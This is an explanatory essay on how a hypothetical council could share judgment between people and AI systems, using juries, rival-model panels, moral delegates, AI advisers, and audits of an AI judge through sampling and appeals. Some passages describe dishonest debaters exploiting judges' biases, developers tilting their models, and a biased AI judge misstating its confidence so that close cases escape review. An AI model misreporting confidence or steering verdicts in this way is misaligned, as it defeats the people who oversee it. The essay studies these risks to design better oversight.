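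Delay can do harm even without a deadline. In the early 2000s, people in the United States began to question whether the system for allocating donated kidneys was fair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the public consultations that followed, which led to a widely praised new method that weighs ten factors. The process took 20 years, and patients needed kidneys throughout. A hospital can't keep a donated kidney until the moral debate is settled, so it has to use the best rule available. But the rule can stay under review, because a change will still help later patients.

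The council can divide its choice in a similar way. It has to decide soon where to put the water supply and the first roads, since the settlers can't live there without them. If both plans need the same first few towns, it can build those and decide on the final population later. It can also put off any decision that depends on a survey due next year.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the council expects to learn. Suppose it has a 40% chance of choosing the worse plan now and a 35% chance after another year. If the wrong plan would do harm L and the delay would do harm C, waiting is better when

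0.05L > C.

A year of soil surveys might well reduce the risk of error that much, but another year of arguing about the value of extra lives might not, especially if the members have stopped changing their minds.

Waiting also favors Plan B, because Plan B is easier to reverse and a council that wants to keep its options open will start with something close to it. A critical-level theorist may see this as simple caution, but to a totalist, each generation of waiting means that a great many people who would have had lives worth living never exist. The settlers who eventually decide will also have grown up with plenty of space, and they may not want to give it up.

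## Can people and AI systems share the judging?

A council that needs a ruling could ask a jury of people, a panel of AI systems, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI judge whose verdicts people check, instead of relying on one judge alone. Each arrangement limits what any one judge can do, but someone can still steer the ruling under any of them.

### A jury of people

The usual argument for juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and seven judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(7, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(7−k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges from seven. The majority is right if k is 4, 5, 6 or 7, which has a probability of

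0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.71.

With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. But when judges do worse than chance, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of seven is right 39% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 16%.

Adding judges helps less when they share the same errors. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four questions in five, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where nearly everyone has the same prejudice. One judge is then right 60% of the time overall, and a majority vote of seven is right about 71% of the time. But no jury, however large, can get past 80%, because a very large jury will get almost every question affected by the prejudice wrong. Seven judges get 97% of those questions wrong, compared with 80% for one judge. Debaters who know about the prejudice will also try to appeal to it on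 questions it hadn't affected.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses this danger. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. An argument that exploits one judge's weakness may not work on the others. If a trick works on a third of people, it will win over a single randomly chosen judge 33% of the time, but a majority of seven randomly chosen judges only 17% of the time. If it works on two thirds of people, those figures rise to 67% and 83%. So a jury protects only against weaknesses that most jurors don't have, and choosing jurors with different outlooks makes it less likely that most of them share one.

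Carro and colleagues list several questions about juries that the argument leaves open, including whether jurors should deliberate and whether some should be AI systems. The group votes in their own experiment don't show how well a jury resists exploitation, because the debaters defended assigned claims and never looked for the claims a jury would judge worst.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, treat biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. The council's vote can cancel out biases that differ, but not a disagreement about values, which isn't an error. For example, if 60% of the public would side with plan B after hearing the advisers, a majority of a random jury of seven will choose B 71% of the time, whether or not B is the better plan.

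Whoever picks the jurors can also influence the jury's decision. Every US jurisdiction except Arizona lets each party to a trial use "peremptory" strikes to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) points out that a party can use its strikes to remove a minority. If a pool of 20 people contains six who lean towards plan A, a party with six strikes can remove them all. The council could draw jurors by public lottery instead. Even then, if 30% of the population leans towards A, about 8% of seven-person juries will include nobody who does. Reserving seats for different groups would solve that problem, but someone would have to decide which groups get seats.

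### Agreement among rival AI systems

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments handing decisions to AI could require the leading models from rival developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to agree on a plan before anyone carries it out. Because the developers don't all have the same values, no developer could easily use its model to promote its own values. Human and AI investigators would check that the models weren't colluding.

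Under this rule, a company can't get a plan approved by tilting its own model, but it can block one. Suppose the council will choose plan A only if three models all favour it, and will otherwise default to plan B because B is easier to reverse. If each company has an independent 10% chance of tilting its model towards B, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

The chance that all three tilt their models towards A is 0.1%. The rule therefore protects very well against steering towards A, but makes steering towards B easier than it would be with one judge. A majority vote would be more balanced, since a company would need at least one other model's vote for whichever plan it preferred.

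The investigators could also find no collusion and still miss a leaning that all three models had picked up from similar training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent AI judges are, using nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

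k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar sets of questions, which favours a human jury over an AI panel.

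Other tests also suggest that a panel of AI judges may correct few of a single judge's mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one small Qwen model, and finds that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent when every judge gets the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judge was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, and without a reliable key nobody could tell whether the judges shared an error or an insight.

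On plans A and B, researchers could measure how often the models agreed but not how often they were wrong together. If three rival models all chose A, the council should probably count that as little more than one opinion. The council would learn more if the models disagreed, because it would then know that at least one company's training had led to a different answer.

### Delegates for different moral theories

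If models from different developers resemble one another, the council could instead tell its AI judges to disagree. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an "automated parliament" in which each AI delegate represents one moral theory. Each delegate writes an answer to the question. The other delegates then edit it in turn, trying to bring it closer to their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest. Finally, every delegate scores every edited answer from 0 to 1. If w_j is the weight that the designers give theory j and s_j is that delegate's score, the answer's total is

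S = Σ w_j s_j,

and the highest total wins.

Suppose the council gives a totalist delegate a weight of 0.5, a critical-level delegate 0.3 and a third delegate, who cares most about keeping options open, 0.2. The delegates score plan A at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, and plan B at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. During the editing, they produce plan C, which starts small but reserves land for later growth, and score it at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The weighted totals are 0.57 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.63 for C. A judge who had to choose between A and B would not have found C, so the editing is the most useful part of the proposal. But whoever chooses the theories and sets their weights can steer the result. If the weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A would win with 0.70 against C's 0.62.

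Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not the editing, using Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The models were given 40 examples that people had scored according to three moral theories, then scored 20 new answers. Their error was 57.3% lower than that of models that gave a single score without examples. The examples alone might explain much of that improvement, so the experiment gives little reason to think that dividing a judge into delegates makes it better.

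The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which a panel of six AI personas, each given a moral outlook or a professional role, debates and votes. In the test, the panel had to choose among four policies for a hospital with too few ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. One was to treat the patients most likely to survive and reassess them every 48 hours, taking the ventilator away from those whose prognosis had become much worse. Another was to go by the chance of survival and break ties with a lottery that slightly favoured health workers and people from deprived areas.

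The researcher ran the debate twice, with panels that shared four personas: a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the second included a Kantian and a legal specialist. Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but three of the four shared personas changed their votes. In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist wanted to reassess patients and move ventilators. In the second, the legal specialist argued that this might be unlawful, and both switched to the lottery. The virtue ethicist, who had chosen the lottery in the first debate, joined the Kantian in supporting a rule against ever taking a ventilator from one patient to benefit another.

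With only one debate per panel, some of these changes may be due to chance. The stable result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the lottery was a compromise that several outlooks could accept for different reasons. The council may have no such option if it must choose between A and B. If two new members can change three other votes, someone who picks the members could change a close result. ADEPT records every argument and vote, which would help the settlers see how a panel reached its decision, but the record can't include the arguments of a persona that nobody invited. The Uehiro Oxford Institute post gives the example of an indigenous health advocate, without whom a panel might never discuss certain injustices. The post recommends using ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than as an oracle, and the council could use it to find out which conclusions depend on who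 is on the panel.

### A human judge with an AI adviser

The council could also keep the verdict for itself but ask an AI system, separate from the two debaters, which side it thinks won. The members would be free to disagree, but the danger is that they would simply adopt the AI's opinion.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how AI advice affects people's answers to everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In the first study, everyone read advice written by a language model, but some thought it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice persuaded both groups equally. In the second study, people first used a model that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. They all then received the same new advice, and the model's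 earlier performance made no difference to how much the new advice persuaded them.

In the third study, the model's recommendation came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The researchers, from the universities of Kent and Oxford, conclude that people follow AI advice if it seems good enough at the time.

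The evidence for deference is somewhat mixed. The researchers expected people who defer to pay attention to an adviser's reliability, but these people did not. Good reasons may also have added little because the dilemmas were familiar. Someone who hears "you should pick up the litter" can supply the reasons themselves. The council's members might pay more attention to reasons when the question is strange and the stakes are high. Still, the results suggest that an adviser with a poor record, or one that gives no reasons, could steer them about as easily as a good one.

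On questions with right answers, researchers can also see whether people know when to disagree with an AI. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, but people knew only that it was right most of the time, not always. They recorded their own answer and how likely they thought it was to be right, then questioned the AI and could revise both. Before questioning it, half of them also read arguments the AI had written for each of the two possible answers.

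On average, people raised the probability they gave to the AI's answer from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the AI. They had some ability to spot its mistakes, since they multiplied their odds on its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Reading arguments for both answers made people more cautious. They raised their odds on the AI's answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other group, and were more accurate when the AI was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Their average Brier score was about 14% higher (worse) than that of people who had not seen the arguments. The council would hear both sides at much greater length, which might make its members less likely to adopt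 the AI's opinion but no better at judging.

Doing their own research may not help either. In a second study, people checked a stronger model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Questioning the AI worked better for some people in the first study. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer even though the AI had first given a wrong one. In 40 of those, the person had got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from different replies, or both. The members can also look for contradictions in an AI's moral advice, since they don't need to know the right answer to do that.

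*Confirmation bias* also cites a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. That is a reason to consult an AI about the parts of a question that people already judge well, and to be wary of joint decisions on the parts where the AI is much better. However, nobody knows whether people or AIs are better at choosing between A and B.

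### Seeing the AI's verdict before or after deciding

If the members see the AI's verdict first, they may read the debate as support for it, and no one will know what they would have thought otherwise. Suppose seven of ten members favour plan A after the AI has recommended it. All seven may have found A's case stronger, or several may have deferred to the AI.

If the council members vote privately before they see the AI's verdict, and support for A then rises from four votes to seven, at least three of them changed their minds after seeing it. The council can ask the members who switched what convinced them. If they name an objection they had overlooked, the AI has helped. If they can only say that the AI must know best, the council can decide whether to count their votes.

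Voting before seeing the AI's answer doesn't prevent people from deferring to it. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first study recorded an answer before consulting the AI, and they still moved strongly towards its view. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much the order matters. *Confirmation bias* cites delaying the AI's answer as one proposed remedy, along with giving arguments for the alternatives and saying how uncertain the AI is. But members who have already committed to an answer may defend a mistake that the AI could have helped them avoid.

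It may be safest to let an adviser comment but not choose. After the first vote, it could point out unanswered objections and factual errors in the members' reasons, then let them vote again. It could still steer them by pointing out more errors on one side, but they could check each point.

The public may not notice whether the members have used their own judgment. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 people evaluate legal decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's. But if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the difference disappeared overall, even when the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, it shrank but did not disappear. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes a flawed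 automated process look legitimate. The settlers might accept a decision as the council's own even if the members had barely read the AI's recommendation. Publishing the private votes from before and after would make this easier to detect.

### Checking an AI judge with samples and appeals

When there are too many debates for people to judge, an AI could judge all of them and people could review some. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely on AI judges to train future systems. They think people should design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure, instead of judging every output.

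A fairly small random sample can reveal obvious mistakes. Suppose an AI judge has given 10,000 verdicts on plans for settlements, and 2% rest on a plain error, such as misreading a harvest figure. The chance that a sample of n verdicts includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^n,

which reaches 95% when n is about 150. If the reviewers recognise the error, they can look for others like it.

A slight tilt on close questions is much harder to find. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts are so close that an unbiased judge would choose the larger settlement half the time, and this judge chooses it 55% of the time. That adds 50 larger settlements. A random sample of 400 verdicts would include about 40 close ones. The reviewers would expect 20 verdicts for the larger settlement from an unbiased judge and 22 from the tilted one, but chance alone typically moves the number by about three. To have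 an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need about 780 close verdicts, which would mean randomly sampling about 7,800 of the 10,000 cases.

Reading the verdicts carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because either answer to a close question is defensible and each of the 50 extra verdicts would come with respectable reasons. Only the total would look suspicious, and only to someone who knew that an unbiased judge would split these cases evenly. If the reviewers had to estimate the right split from human verdicts on a separate set of close questions, they would need about 1,560 cases in each set, more close cases than the AI has judged.

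The reviewers could save effort by sampling mainly close questions, but they would first have to identify them. If they relied on the AI's stated confidence, a biased judge might report that a close case was clear, and they would never look at it. A split vote in a human jury, such as four to three, could identify close cases instead. *AI safety via debate* suggests checking a judge against a majority vote, as a stronger signal. But this comparison will not reveal a bias that the jurors share with the AI, and if the AI judges better than they do, some of its best verdicts will look like mistakes.

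Appeals make use of what the people affected know. Someone who lives near a proposed reservoir may notice an error that a random reviewer would miss. But if people appeal 5% of verdicts and reviewers overturn 30% of those, the AI's verdict still stands in 98.5% of cases.

Appeals can introduce a bias that the judge didn't have. Suppose an AI judge makes 100 errors in favour of large settlements and 100 in favour of small ones. Landowners who want fewer neighbours appeal against 60 of the errors that favour large settlements. The people who would have lived in the larger settlements don't exist yet, so only 10 of the errors that favour small ones are appealed. If every appeal succeeds, 40 errors in favour of large settlements remain and 90 in favour of small ones. An official who could appeal on behalf of future people would reduce the imbalance, although whoever appointed that official would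 gain some influence over the outcome.

The reviewers should hear each appeal without seeing the AI's verdict, or they may defer to it. They should also review some verdicts that nobody has appealed. Otherwise, a company could escape scrutiny by making sure its judge's errors fell on people unlikely to complain.

For plans A and B, the timing of a review matters as much as who does it. Checking a sample of the judge's earlier verdicts might give the council a reason to distrust it, but samples checked after construction begins would come too late. An appeal also has to come before then, so the council should publish the verdict and the debate while construction can still be postponed.
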